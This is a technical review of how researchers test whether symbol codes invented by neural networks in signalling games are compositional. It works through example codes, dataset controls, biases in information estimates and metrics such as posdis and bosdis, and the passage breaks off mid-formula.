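# Are the Discrete Codes That Neural Networks Invent Compositional? Measuring Learned Symbols Against Known Features

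## What a learned code is, and what it means for one to be compositional

A learned code is a mapping from inputs to strings of discrete symbols that neural networks develop in training, with no meanings assigned to the symbols in advance. Most research on such codes comes from a field called emergent communication. Its experiments train two networks together on a task that they can solve only if one passes information to the other, and they can communicate only through a short string of symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, stress that the symbols start with no meaning or rules of use; the networks develop both during training.

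English describes a red triangle with one word for the colour and one for the shape, and it reuses those words, with the same meanings, in "red square" and "green triangle". A code that works this way is compositional. A network could instead give every object its own string, with no relation between the string for a red triangle and the string for a red square. Such a code is holistic, meaning that only whole messages have meaning.

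### The signalling game

The usual task is a version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender knows the state of the world, and a receiver, who does not, has to act. Each state has one right action, both players gain when the receiver takes it, and the sender can help only by sending one signal from a fixed stock. With two states and two signals there are two perfect solutions, which differ only in which signal stands for which state, and nothing in the game favours either. The players can also get stuck if the sender gives the same signal in every state, because the receiver can then do no better than ignore it and guess.

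In the modern experiments, both players are neural networks, and the signal is a message, a string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The channel capacity, or number of possible messages, is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length, so 100 symbols in three positions give a million messages. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) survey about ten years of this work in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* and sort most of the experiments into two versions of the game.

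In the referential version, the receiver picks the sender's input out of a set of candidates. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, showed the sender a photograph and had it emit up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. The receiver then used the message to pick out that photograph from a set that also contained 127 others, called distractors. In the reconstruction version, the receiver has no candidates and must rebuild the input from the message alone. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used abstract inputs with two to four attributes (dimensions such as colour or shape), each with 4 to 100 possible values (such as red or round). Their receiver read the whole message and then assigned a probability to each possible value of every attribute. The pair succeeded when the rebuilt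 input matched the original.

In the referential game, a message only has to distinguish the target from the other candidates, called distractors, while in the reconstruction game it must always convey every attribute. Chaabouni and colleagues preferred reconstruction partly because earlier codes had turned out to depend on the number and distribution of the distractors.

Researchers have recently had language models play the same game. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two language-model agents play 200 rounds with eight objects that differ in colour, shape and size, and the receiver chooses among four candidates. Such agents are an awkward test of where composition comes from. As Bailey and colleagues point out, a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of compositional language, whereas networks that start from nothing have no such language to copy.

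### Training through discrete symbols

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each weight would change the error and then adjusts the weights accordingly. The choice of a symbol breaks this chain. A small change in the sender's weights either leaves the chosen symbol as it was or flips it to a different one, so there is no slope to follow back from the receiver's error to the sender. One remedy is REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning: the sender samples a message, the pair receives a reward or not, and the update makes the sampled choices more likely in proportion to the reward. This needs no slope, but the estimates are noisy, because any one sample covers so few of the possible messages. The other common remedy, the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, replaces the hard choice with a soft blend of all the symbols. If the sender gives symbol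 k the probability pₖ, the method adds a random number gₖ to its logarithm and computes the weight of that symbol in the blend as

wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ).

At a low temperature τ, the blend consists almost entirely of one symbol. The blend varies smoothly with the sender's weights, so backpropagation works again.

A blend can carry far more information than a symbol can, and when Havrylov and Titov trained with blends and tested with real symbols, success fell by up to 20%. They therefore used a "straight-through" variant, in which the receiver always gets a real symbol but the gradients are computed as if it had received the blend. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge, although it did better when messages were a single symbol long. Both methods are still standard. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit on which many of these experiments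 run, supports both, and *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) describes a referential game with Gumbel-softmax as about as "vanilla" a system as the field studies. Chaabouni and colleagues combined the two approaches, training the receiver with backpropagation and the sender with REINFORCE.

The training method can affect how a code distributes information. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), a speaker network sends eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32 to an executor network, which must carry out a sequence of geometric and colour operations. The code trained by reward alone spread information along the message, and replacing one symbol at a time cut accuracy by 0.47 at the first position and by 0.11 at the last. The code trained by gradient concentrated the information in the first two positions.

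Autoencoders also learn codes. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. When that version consists of discrete symbols, the encoder and decoder are very nearly the sender and receiver in a reconstruction game. The best-known design of this kind is the VQ-VAE, from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). Its encoder turns the input into vectors, the model replaces each vector with the nearest one in a learned codebook, and the index of that codebook entry serves as the symbol. *CtD* (2026) combines the two approaches by putting a learned codebook inside a referential game. Whether the code is compositional is also a question for autoencoders, but *Neural Language of Thought Models* (2024) points out a complication for images. Each VQ-VAE symbol covers a local patch of the image, while colour and shape belong to objects,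 which may span many patches.

### Three codes for nine objects

Linguists and philosophers have a standard statement of what it is to be compositional, which often goes under Frege's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives it roughly as follows: the structure of a complex expression, together with the meanings of its parts, determines what the whole expression means. A more exact version pairs every rule of grammar with a rule of meaning. Write m(e) for the meaning of an expression e, and let F be a grammatical operation that joins expressions e₁ to eₖ into a longer one. The language is compositional if for each such F there is an operation G on meanings with

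m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

For "red triangle", F puts the adjective before the noun, and G takes the set of red things and the set of triangles and keeps the things that are in both. Swapping a part for a synonym therefore cannot change the meaning of the whole.

Holistic codes are mostly defined by contrast with compositional ones. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) calls an encoding holistic if it gives different inputs different messages but ignores the structure of what it encodes. A compositional encoding represents each underlying factor as a separate string and joins the strings end to end. The paper acknowledges that this is a toy definition and that the right one depends on how complicated the factors are.

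For example, suppose we have nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, and we name each with two symbols from the vocabulary a, b, c. There are nine possible messages, one per object. Here are three codes that use them all.

| Code | Colour | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1: one slot per attribute | red | aa | ab | ac |
| | green | ba | bb | bc |
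| | blue | ca | cb | cc |
| Code 2: holistic | red | aa | ab | bc |
| | green | ba | cc | ca |
| | blue | cb | bb | ac |
| Code 3: entangled but lawful | red | aa | bc | cb |
| | green | bb | ca | ac |
| | blue | cc | ab | ba |

In Code 1 the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Code 2 is a list of arbitrary labels. A rule generates Code 3, although it looks as arbitrary as Code 2. The rule numbers red, green and blue as 0, 1 and 2, and does the same for circle, square and triangle and for the symbols a, b and c. The first symbol is colour plus shape and the second is colour minus shape, both modulo 3 (counting wraps round from 2 to 0). A green triangle has colour 1 and shape 2. The sum is 3, which wraps to 0, or a, and the difference is −1, which wraps to 2, or c, so the message is ac. The code is entangled because each symbol depends on both attributes. A message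 that begins with b could be about a red square, a green circle or a blue triangle, so b on its own rules out no colour and no shape.

A receiver that has learned any one of these codes can identify all nine objects correctly, so success at the task cannot show which kind of code a pair of networks has found. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, make the same point about compositional and holistic codes in general. In their experiments, all the training procedures they compared led to near-perfect play, but the resulting codes differed a good deal in structure.

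A compositional code is also unlikely to arise by chance. Ren and colleagues count the possible codes for a world of four objects and four messages. Of the 256 possible codes, 24 give every object its own message, and only 8 of those are compositional in the way Code 1 is. For the nine objects here, their formulas give 387,420,489 possible codes, of which 362,880 are unambiguous and 72 have one slot per attribute, or one in 5,040 of the unambiguous codes. Training does not draw codes at random, so these are not the odds in any actual experiment. Ren and colleagues also call every unambiguous code holistic unless it uses separate symbols for separate attributes, so their definitions would group Code 3, which follows a rule, with the arbitrary Code 2.

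### Why it matters which kind a network has

The difference matters most to someone who has to read the code. To read Code 1, they need a dictionary of six entries, three for each slot, and the rule that both slots apply. To read Code 2, they need all nine entries. This difference in size is small, but it grows quickly with more attributes or values. Two of the settings that Chaabouni and colleagues tested have 10,000 inputs each, one with two attributes of 100 values and the other with four attributes of ten values. A code with one slot per attribute would need 200 dictionary entries in the first setting and 40 in the second, while a holistic code would need 10,000 in either. Learning 9,000 of those would not help a reader understand the other 1,000. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* that a lookup table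 for whole messages grows exponentially with message length, while a table of words with a simple rule for joining them grows only in proportion to the vocabulary.

Lazaridou and Baroni compare decoding emergent messages to linguistic fieldwork with an alien race, where nobody knows in advance how to divide a message into words or whether a symbol keeps its meaning across contexts. Chaabouni and colleagues cite their own trouble with highly entangled codes as evidence that compositional ones are easier for people to read. Learned symbols now also appear outside small games. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a language model to reason in reserved tokens with no prior meaning, instead of a chain of thought in ordinary words. Anyone who wanted to follow that reasoning would first have to find out what kind of code the tokens form.

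Code 3 has a very short description. If the symbols are treated as numbers, the colour is twice their sum and the shape is twice the difference when the second is subtracted from the first, both modulo 3. Anyone who knows this rule can decode every message. But someone trying to work out the code symbol by symbol would get nowhere, because no symbol stands for a particular colour or shape. A code can therefore have a short rule that a reader couldn't find by looking at the symbols.

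### What the bare principle leaves open

Taken literally, Frege's principle is too weak to separate compositional codes from arbitrary ones. In Code 2, suppose the "meaning" of a in the first slot is only the fact that a stands there, the same goes for every other symbol and slot, and the combining rule is the table of nine entries. The parts and their arrangement then determine the meaning of every message, so Code 2 counts as compositional even though it is the most arbitrary of the three codes. Elmoznino and colleagues make this objection with idioms. A function that maps "kicked the bucket" to its idiomatic meaning is still a function, and the principle doesn't restrict which functions count. They also object that the principle gives only a yes or a no, whereas compositionality is a matter of degree. English, for example, is largely compositional despite its idioms.

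So a usable definition needs some further restriction and should preferably yield a number. Measures in this field use four standard quantities.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome whose possible values have probabilities p has an entropy of −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. When all nine objects are equally common, their colour has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and the whole object has twice that.

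Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. In Code 1 the first symbol determines the colour, so their mutual information is the full 1.58 bits. In Code 2, when the first symbol is *a*, the object is red in two cases out of three and blue in the third, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the colour. A first symbol of *c* also leaves 0.92 bits, and *b* leaves all 1.58. The average is 1.14, so the first symbol carries 0.44 bits of information about colour. Even an arbitrary code has some association between symbols and features by chance, at least in a world this small.

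Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance from ab to ac is 1. The strings abc and bca differ in all three positions, but the distance between them is only 2, because deleting the a at the front of abc and adding one at the end gives bca.

Rank correlation, here usually Spearman's, measures how closely the orderings of two lists of numbers match. It replaces each number with its rank in its list and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. Suppose the objects in three pairs are 1, 2 and 5 apart, and the messages for those pairs are 1, 3 and 2 apart. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, so the correlation is 0.5.

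Researchers have used these quantities to supply the missing restriction in different ways, which has led to three views of what compositional means. The first view is that each symbol should stand for one feature, so researchers measure how much a symbol, or a position in the message, reveals about a single attribute and no other. The second requires only that similar inputs get similar messages, whatever the individual symbols stand for. The third is that a rule should rebuild messages from their parts, and a code is less compositional the more error the rebuilding leaves. Code 1 meets all three requirements, but Code 3 is harder to classify because it has a rule but no symbol that stands for a feature.

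## Building inputs with known features, and the controls a test needs

All three views compare messages with the features of the inputs, so researchers have to know those features beforehand. They build the inputs themselves from attributes they choose, since nobody could list every way two street photographs differ. They also need controls, because a code can score well for reasons unrelated to composition.

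### From attributes to inputs

To build a factorised dataset, a researcher picks attributes and the values each can take, lists every combination of those values, and turns each combination into an input for the network. Two attributes with five values each give 25 combinations, and adding a third attribute with four values makes 100.

The simplest input is a string of zeros and ones. Chaabouni and colleagues gave each attribute a block with one slot per value, put a 1 in the slot for the object's value and a 0 in the others, and joined the blocks. With three colours and three shapes, a green triangle becomes 010 001. Unlike an image, this vector gives the sender attributes that are already separated.

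For images, a graphics program draws each combination of features. The 3D Shapes dataset shows one object in a coloured room. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) lists its factors as the colours of the floor, the wall and the object (10 each), four shapes, eight sizes and 15 camera angles, which gives 480,000 images. Two other datasets are dSprites, a common set of flat shapes that vary in outline, scale, orientation and position, and MPI3D, which shows a robot arm holding an object. Few experiments use every factor. The 2025 study varied only colour, size and shape, and used three of the four shapes, for 240 combinations.

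Images rarely contain only the features that a message should convey, and researchers usually randomise the others, which are called nuisance features. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) generated several images for each chosen combination of relevant factors, with the remaining factors drawn at random. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, did the same with simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The ball's elasticity and friction took five values each, and each of the 25 combinations had 12 scenes in which the ball's colour, the lighting and the starting position varied independently. If every highly elastic ball had been red, a symbol for red would have looked like a symbol for high elasticity.

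Whether a feature is a nuisance depends on the task. Kaszyński's receiver only had to identify which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction, so lighting was irrelevant. A receiver that must rebuild the whole image must also reproduce the lighting, so it can help if the sender uses symbols to encode it.

### Counting inputs and messages

If each of n attributes has v values, there are vⁿ inputs. The channel capacity can equal, exceed or fall short of that number, as these three channels for a grid of 25 inputs show.

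| Channel | Capacity | Compared with 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols, 2 positions | 25 | equal |
| 5 symbols, 3 positions | 125 | exceeds by 100 |
| 4 symbols, 2 positions | 16 | falls short by 9 |

When there are as many possible messages as inputs, a perfect code uses every message exactly once. With 125 messages, the sender can use several messages for one input, or include a position that only repeats information from another. With 16 messages, some inputs must share a message, and a receiver that gives one answer per message can be right about at most 16 of the 25 inputs (64%).

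A code with one slot per attribute fits the 25-message channel exactly, but trained networks have trouble on a large grid when there are only as many possible messages as inputs. Chaabouni and colleagues got successful runs with 25 inputs and 25 messages and with 100 of each, but none with 10,000 of each. On grids of 625 inputs or more, the smallest number of possible messages that worked was on average 5.9 times the number of inputs. Experimenters therefore allow more messages than inputs, sometimes far more. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* describes the images of 3D Shapes with messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 15, which makes about 577 billion messages possible, over a million for each image.

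Two of the three compositionality scores that Chaabouni and colleagues used fell as channel capacity rose, so a difference in score between two experiments may come from a difference in channel capacity.

### Holding out combinations

Many experiments also test whether the pair can communicate about combinations left out of training. For example, the researcher trains the networks on blue triangles and red circles and keeps blue circles for the test. Chaabouni and colleagues held out a random 10% of the combinations.

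A random split could in principle remove some value from training altogether, and then the test would involve an unfamiliar value and not only an unfamiliar combination. This is unlikely. Of the 53,130 ways to hold out five cells of a 5 by 5 grid, only ten remove a whole row or column. For n attributes with N values each, and a fraction p of the combinations in training, the *Compressive-Expressive* paper proves that the probability of losing any value is at most

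nN(1 − 1/N)^(pNⁿ).

With two attributes of 100 values and 90% of the combinations in training, that is about 10⁻³⁷.

Unevenness is a more realistic problem on a small grid. Five random cells might include four from the same row, and the network would then see that row's value with only one partner. Kaszyński avoided this with a Latin square, an arrangement of letters in which each letter occurs once in every row and once in every column. Holding out the cells of a single letter removes one cell per row and column, for example like this:

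| Elasticity | Friction 0.1 | Friction 0.3 | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.7 | Friction 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | train | train | test | train | train |
| 0.3 | test | train | train | train | train |
| 0.5 | train | train | train | train | test |
| 0.7 | train | test | train | train | train |
| 0.9 | train | train | train | test | train |

Each value appears in training with four of its five partners and in the test with the fifth. Only 120 of the 53,130 possible choices have this property, so a random choice would almost never have it.

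With three or more attributes, some held-out combinations differ more from the training items than others. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) grades a split by how many attributes a test item shares with the most similar training item. Suppose training lacks small blue cubes but includes small red cubes. A network that fuses size and shape into a single label, "small cube", can still handle a small blue cube, because it learned both the label and the colour in training. To detect the fusion, the researcher must hold out small cubes of every colour. Across more than 5,000 trained vision models, accuracy mostly fell as test items shared fewer attributes with the training items.

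Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that a network with fused attributes cannot pass the stricter kind of split. I read this as applying to codes that give each pair an arbitrary label. Code 3 also mixes colour with shape, but its rule gives a message even for pairs that were not in training.

Some splits hold out values instead of combinations. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) has "interpolation" splits, which remove values from the middle of a range, and "extrapolation" splits, which remove them from the end. Camposampiero and colleagues found that no model they tested handled unseen values well. That failure is not evidence against composition, because a model could combine its existing symbols correctly and still have no symbol for a new value.

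### New combinations that are not new

A train/test split can leak if two different labels describe the same image. A square rotated by 90 degrees looks identical to an unrotated one, so a researcher who holds out "square, 90 degrees" but trains on "square, 0 degrees" is testing on an image from the training set. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, dealt with this ambiguity in dSprites by keeping only the 10 of its 40 orientations that fall within a quarter turn, which cut the dataset from 737,280 images to 184,320.

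Leaks are harder to spot when the combinations are sequences of operations. Flipping a picture left to right and then top to bottom gives the same result as a half turn. If the half turn is in training, holding out the pair of flips doesn't test whether the network can handle a new combination. Data augmentation, which adds rotated or recoloured copies to the training data, creates many more such overlaps. Training on "shift left, then turn red into blue" with rotated and recoloured copies also covers "shift up, then turn green into yellow". In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, an audit found that only 6 of 212 held-out pairs of operations were really new. The remedy is to compare what the items look like, or what the operations do, instead of their labels.

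### Controls on the channel

A receiver sometimes does well without using the message, for instance when some answers are much more common than others. To rule this out, researchers give the receiver a message that the sender wrote for a different input. When *Learning a non-linguistic code* did this on held-out pairs, the share of correct cells in the output grid fell from 0.87 to 0.35 for the code trained by gradient, and almost no grid was entirely correct. So the receiver needed the right message to do well. This control doesn't test whether a code is compositional, because swapping messages would reduce accuracy as much for Code 2 as for Code 1.

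A finer shuffle does give evidence about composition. Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled the symbols in one position across all messages and left the other positions alone. In a fairly well separated code, with three positions for two attributes, shuffling the third position cut accuracy on one attribute to 1% and left the other at 100%. In a much more entangled code, the same shuffle cut accuracy to 15% on one attribute and 20% on the other.

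A single-symbol channel provides a baseline because its codes cannot be compositional. For example, the researcher can replace two positions of five symbols each with one position of 25 symbols. The capacity is the same, but a message no longer has parts that could carry separate meanings. In Kaszyński's experiment, this control scored 71.2% on held-out combinations, while two-position codes scored 79.3% when they were compositional by his measure and 75.9% when they were not. Most of the success on new combinations therefore didn't depend on composition. One likely reason is that the values are ordered, so a sender that gives an unfamiliar ball the symbol of a similar one will often get the comparison right.

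Researchers also need to repeat training with many random seeds, so that the runs differ only in their random starting point. Kaszyński ran the same two-sender set-up 80 times. The mean score for composition was 0.44, but the scores fell into two groups, with 43 runs above his threshold of 0.4 and 37 below it, most of those under 0.3. At those rates, someone who ran only three seeds would get all three on the same side of the threshold about a quarter of the time, and might report that the set-up always, or never, produces a compositional code.

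### Controls on the score

The measures also need testing, for example on codes whose structure the researcher designed. Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three miniature codes by hand, each with a different message for each of 16 inputs. One code used fixed positions for each attribute, and another used separate symbols for each attribute and relied much less on position. A measure based on positions scored the first code 1 and the second 0.43, while a measure based only on symbol counts scored them 0.42 and 1. A low score may therefore mean only that the code is compositional in a way the measure does not detect.

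A test also needs codes with no structure, to mark the other end of the scale. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, used two kinds. Their holistic code draws whole messages without replacement, so every input gets its own. Their random code draws each symbol independently, so different inputs can get the same message, as when a gold square and a red rectangle both get "fb" in their printed example. For a code that networks have learned, the closest equivalent is to reassign its messages to the inputs at random and recompute the score, many times over. This keeps the same set of messages and destroys only their relation to the inputs, so it gives the score to expect by chance.

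On a small grid, chance scores can be well above zero. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is meant to measure how far each position in a message carries information about only one attribute. Each position's score is the gap between its information about the best-conveyed attribute and its information about the runner-up, divided by the position's entropy. Posdis is the average of these scores, with a maximum of 1. In the holistic Code 2, the first symbol carries 0.44 bits about colour and none about shape, and the second carries 0.67 bits about shape and 0.44 about colour. Dividing the gaps by the entropy of 1.58 bits gives 0.28 and 0.14, so posdis is 0.21. The average over all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine messages to the nine objects is 0.18, so a score of 0.21 on this grid is not a sign of structure.

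The chance level also depends on the formula. Kaszyński divides by the information about the best-conveyed attribute instead of the entropy. With his formula, Code 2 scores 0.67 and the average over all assignments is 0.40. His grid is larger, so its chance level will be different. Without knowing that level, we cannot treat the average of 0.24 among his non-compositional runs as partial composition.

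### How small samples inflate mutual information

The association in Code 2 is accidental but real, because the nine objects are all the possible inputs. On a large grid, or with images, researchers usually estimate mutual information from a sample, which adds apparent association that the code does not have.

The standard estimate treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. A finite sample misses some rare outcomes, so the estimate of an entropy tends to be too low, by about (r − 1)/2n for r possible outcomes and n observations. Mutual information equals the entropy of the symbol, plus the entropy of the attribute, minus the entropy of the two together. The joint table has the most cells and so the largest shortfall, and subtracting a number that is too low leaves a result that is too high. For r symbols and s attribute values, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy,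 Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the excess as

(r − 1)(s − 1)/2n,

plus terms that vanish faster as n grows. The formula is in natural units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. With ten symbols, ten colours and 500 messages, the estimate is about 0.12 bits too high. With 5,000 messages, the excess is 0.012 bits.

Subtracting the excess works when the sample is large relative to the number of cells in the table. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), the correction was about 0.1 bits when the cells were well filled but averaged 3.7 bits when they were sparse. In the sparse case, some corrected values fell below −3 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

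The problem is worst when each whole message is treated as one outcome. If messages have eight symbols from a vocabulary of 32, hardly any message occurs twice, so each one in the sample seems to identify its input perfectly. *Learning a non-linguistic code* generated messages at random and found that their normalised mutual information with the rules reached 1, the maximum. The paper therefore fitted a decoder on half of the episodes and tested it on the other half. On the random messages, the decoder did no better than guessing.

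Scrambling also gives neuroscientists a baseline when they measure how much a cell's firing reveals about a stimulus. In *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times and counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded the largest shuffled one. They also subtracted the average shuffled value as an estimate of the bias, which is riskier. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* finds that this subtraction mostly leaves the estimate too low. According to *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, this happens because shuffling spreads the responses to each stimulus over more outcomes, which makes them harder to sample and increases the bias.

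In the nine-object codes, too, random assignments give the first symbol an average of 0.49 bits about colour. Subtracting that from the full 1.58 bits in Code 1 would leave only 1.10, making a perfect code look as if it had lost about a third of its information. Reporting the real score next to the range of scrambled scores is safer.

### What attribute grids leave out

In a full grid, every value of one attribute occurs equally often with every value of the others, so the attributes are independent. In the world, features are correlated. If most yellow fruit is also curved, a single symbol for "yellow and curved" would be efficient, but on a grid the same symbol counts as entangled. In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) give a reason to separate features anyway. They argue that languages have a word for water but none for "water and the wind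 is blowing" because water turns up in many situations, which makes a word for water alone more useful.

Grids also make all values equally common. Auersperger and Pecina made one of 100 values rare by including it in only three training items. The architecture that Chaabouni and colleagues used then scored 0.91 on an ordinary random test set and 0.00 on new combinations with the rare value. Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge the objection that three examples may be too few for a network to learn the value at all, in which case the result is little evidence about whether the network can combine it with others. Even so, a random split of a uniform grid would not have revealed the weakness.

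Finally, a grid of colours and shapes requires only one kind of combination, in which a red triangle is anything that is both red and a triangle. Other combinations are less simple. As Korbak and colleagues point out, a good cook is not just someone who is both good and a cook, and "biggest apple" depends on the other apples. Most grids don't require networks to develop rules for negation, word order or relations between objects. Grids also lack nested categories, such as poodles within dogs and dogs within animals. To study these, researchers build hierarchical datasets from a tree.

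## The view that each symbol should stand for one feature

On the first view, a code is compositional if each symbol keeps its own meaning whatever symbols surround it. Chaabouni and colleagues illustrate this with two symbols, r and l. If r always refers to red and l always refers to light weight, a code that combines them to describe a light red object is intuitively compositional. The code is not compositional if r and l convey "red" and "light" only when they occur together, and other symbols convey those features elsewhere.

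The best argument for this view is that a person can write a dictionary for such a code. Someone who sees r in ten messages can look for what the ten objects have in common, write down "red", and rely on that entry in the eleventh message. They can also check each entry separately, so a mistake about l does not affect the entry for r. Code 3 cannot be worked out gradually in this way. Separate meanings also allow precise interventions. When Kaszyński blanked one position in messages from his compositional codes, accuracy fell by about 15% on the physical property that the position encoded and by less than 3% on the others.

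Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, argue that stable meanings are enough for compositionality under the mild assumption that the code has several symbols for several properties and that these symbols can occur in the same message. The meaning of the whole then follows from the parts. They acknowledge that natural language doesn't fully meet this standard, since words often, but not always, keep their meaning across contexts. Chaabouni and colleagues likewise accept that languages combine meanings in more complicated ways, but they defend the simple standard as adequate for current experiments, where an input is just a set of attribute values.

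The idea comes from representation learning, which studies the vectors that networks use internally to encode data. A vector is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one underlying factor, such as the lighting in a photograph or the size of an object. Chaabouni and colleagues adapted a 2018 measure of disentanglement by Chen and colleagues. For each factor, the original measure finds the two numbers in the vector that carry the most information about it and calculates the difference between those amounts of information. Chaabouni and colleagues instead start with each symbol and compare the two attributes it carries the most information about. Spreading one attribute over two symbols therefore lowers the original score but need not lower theirs.

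### Positions and letters

Their measure for positions is posdis, introduced earlier. For messages of length L, with sⱼ as the symbol in position j, its formula is

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here a₁ is the attribute conveyed best, a₂ is the second best, and H is entropy. The average leaves out positions that always hold the same symbol. Posdis is high for codes in which a symbol's position shows which attribute it describes, as in English adjective-noun phrases. Bailey and colleagues give the example "orange orange", which is unambiguous because the first word gives the colour and the second gives the fruit.

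In Code 1, each position depends on only one attribute, so posdis is 1. Code 2 has the near-chance score of 0.21 calculated earlier. Code 3 scores 0 because no single symbol narrows down the colour or the shape. Code 2, an arbitrary list, therefore scores higher than Code 3, which follows a short rule. People who hold this view can accept that result, because someone reading symbol by symbol would learn a little from Code 2 and nothing from Code 3.

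Order is not the only way to keep meanings apart. "Cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats", because each word has its own meaning wherever it stands. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, is meant for codes of this kind. It replaces the symbol in a position with nᵥ, the number of times that symbol v occurs anywhere in the message, and averages over the V symbols in the vocabulary:

bosdis = (1/V) Σᵥ [I(nᵥ; a₁) − I(nᵥ; a₂)] / H(nᵥ).

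Code 1 scores 0 on this measure, the lowest possible score. The letter a means red in the first slot and circle in the second, so the number of a's in a message carries 0.47 bits about colour and 0.47 bits about shape, a gap of zero. The gap is also zero for b and c. Code 3 also scores 0. Code 2 scores 0.13, because all three of its messages for triangles happen to contain exactly one c. This measure therefore ranks Code 1, which is plainly compositional and gets a perfect score on the related measure, below Code 2, which is a list of arbitrary labels.

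Bosdis can also be 1 when posdis is 0. This happens if the colours keep the letters a, b and c, the shapes get d, e and f, and the sender chooses the order by tossing a coin, so that a red circle is sometimes "ad" and sometimes "da". We therefore can't conclude much about a code from a low score on either measure without knowing the other score. The two scores often diverge on trained codes as well, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 across Chaabouni and colleagues' successful runs.

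### What to divide by

Two versions of posdis are in use. In 2026, *CtD* still divided by entropy, while Kaszyński divided by the position's largest mutual information. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so Kaszyński's version never gives a lower score than the original (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and it can give a much higher one. For example, a position with an entropy of 1.58 bits that carries 0.1 bits about colour and nothing about shape scores 0.06 with the original formula and 1 with Kaszyński's. The two agree when the best-conveyed attribute completely determines the symbol. Otherwise, scores from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

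Neither choice is right in every case. If every colour and shape in Code 1 has two interchangeable symbols and the sender picks between them at random, each position has six equally common symbols and an entropy of 2.58 bits, of which 1.58 are about its attribute. The original posdis falls from 1 to 0.61, although each symbol still has a single meaning and the reader only needs a longer dictionary. Kaszyński's version stays at 1, which seems better here. But it also gives full marks to the nearly useless position with 0.1 bits, where the original is more sensible. Dividing by entropy lowers the score for any variation that the attribute doesn't explain, whether it comes from harmless synonyms or noise.

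A different problem is that an extra position can lower posdis even though the dictionary for the other positions works as well as before. Suppose we add a third symbol to Code 1, equal to colour plus shape, modulo 3, which a receiver could use to detect a garbled message. On its own, this check symbol carries no information about either attribute, so it scores 0, and posdis falls to 0.67 under both formulas. If the third symbol repeated the colour instead, posdis would stay at 1.

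Something similar happened in the better separated of the two trained codes in Chaabouni and colleagues' shuffling test. The third position specialised in the first attribute and the second position in the second attribute, but they used only 98 and 96 different symbols for 100 values each, so some values had to share a symbol. The first position carried some information about both attributes and resolved the ambiguous cases. Chaabouni and colleagues call this "leaky disentanglement". The receiver still identified 89% of the first attribute's values when only the third position was intact, and 68% of the second attribute's values when only the second position was. Posdis for the whole code was 0.70, mainly because the first position scored between 0.2 and 0.3. A person could read much of this code with two separate dictionaries, but would need the first position to read all of it.

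Posdis can also be too high, because it doesn't measure whether the message conveys every attribute. A code that gave the colour twice and omitted the shape would score 1. This isn't a problem if researchers compute the score only for pairs that succeed at a task requiring both attributes.

### Groups of positions

An attribute may need more than one symbol. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) used inputs with six attributes of ten values each and messages made of zeros and ones. Distinguishing ten values takes a block of four binary symbols, since three give only 8 patterns and four give 16. A code with a separate block for each attribute therefore needs 24 symbols, while an arbitrary code could label all one million inputs with 20.

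They introduced residual entropy to detect such blocks. It divides the positions among the n attributes, one group for each, and measures how much uncertainty about an attribute is left for someone who sees only its group. If z[pᵢ] is the part of the message in the group for attribute aᵢ, then

residual entropy = minₚ (1/n) Σᵢ H(aᵢ | z[pᵢ]) / H(aᵢ),

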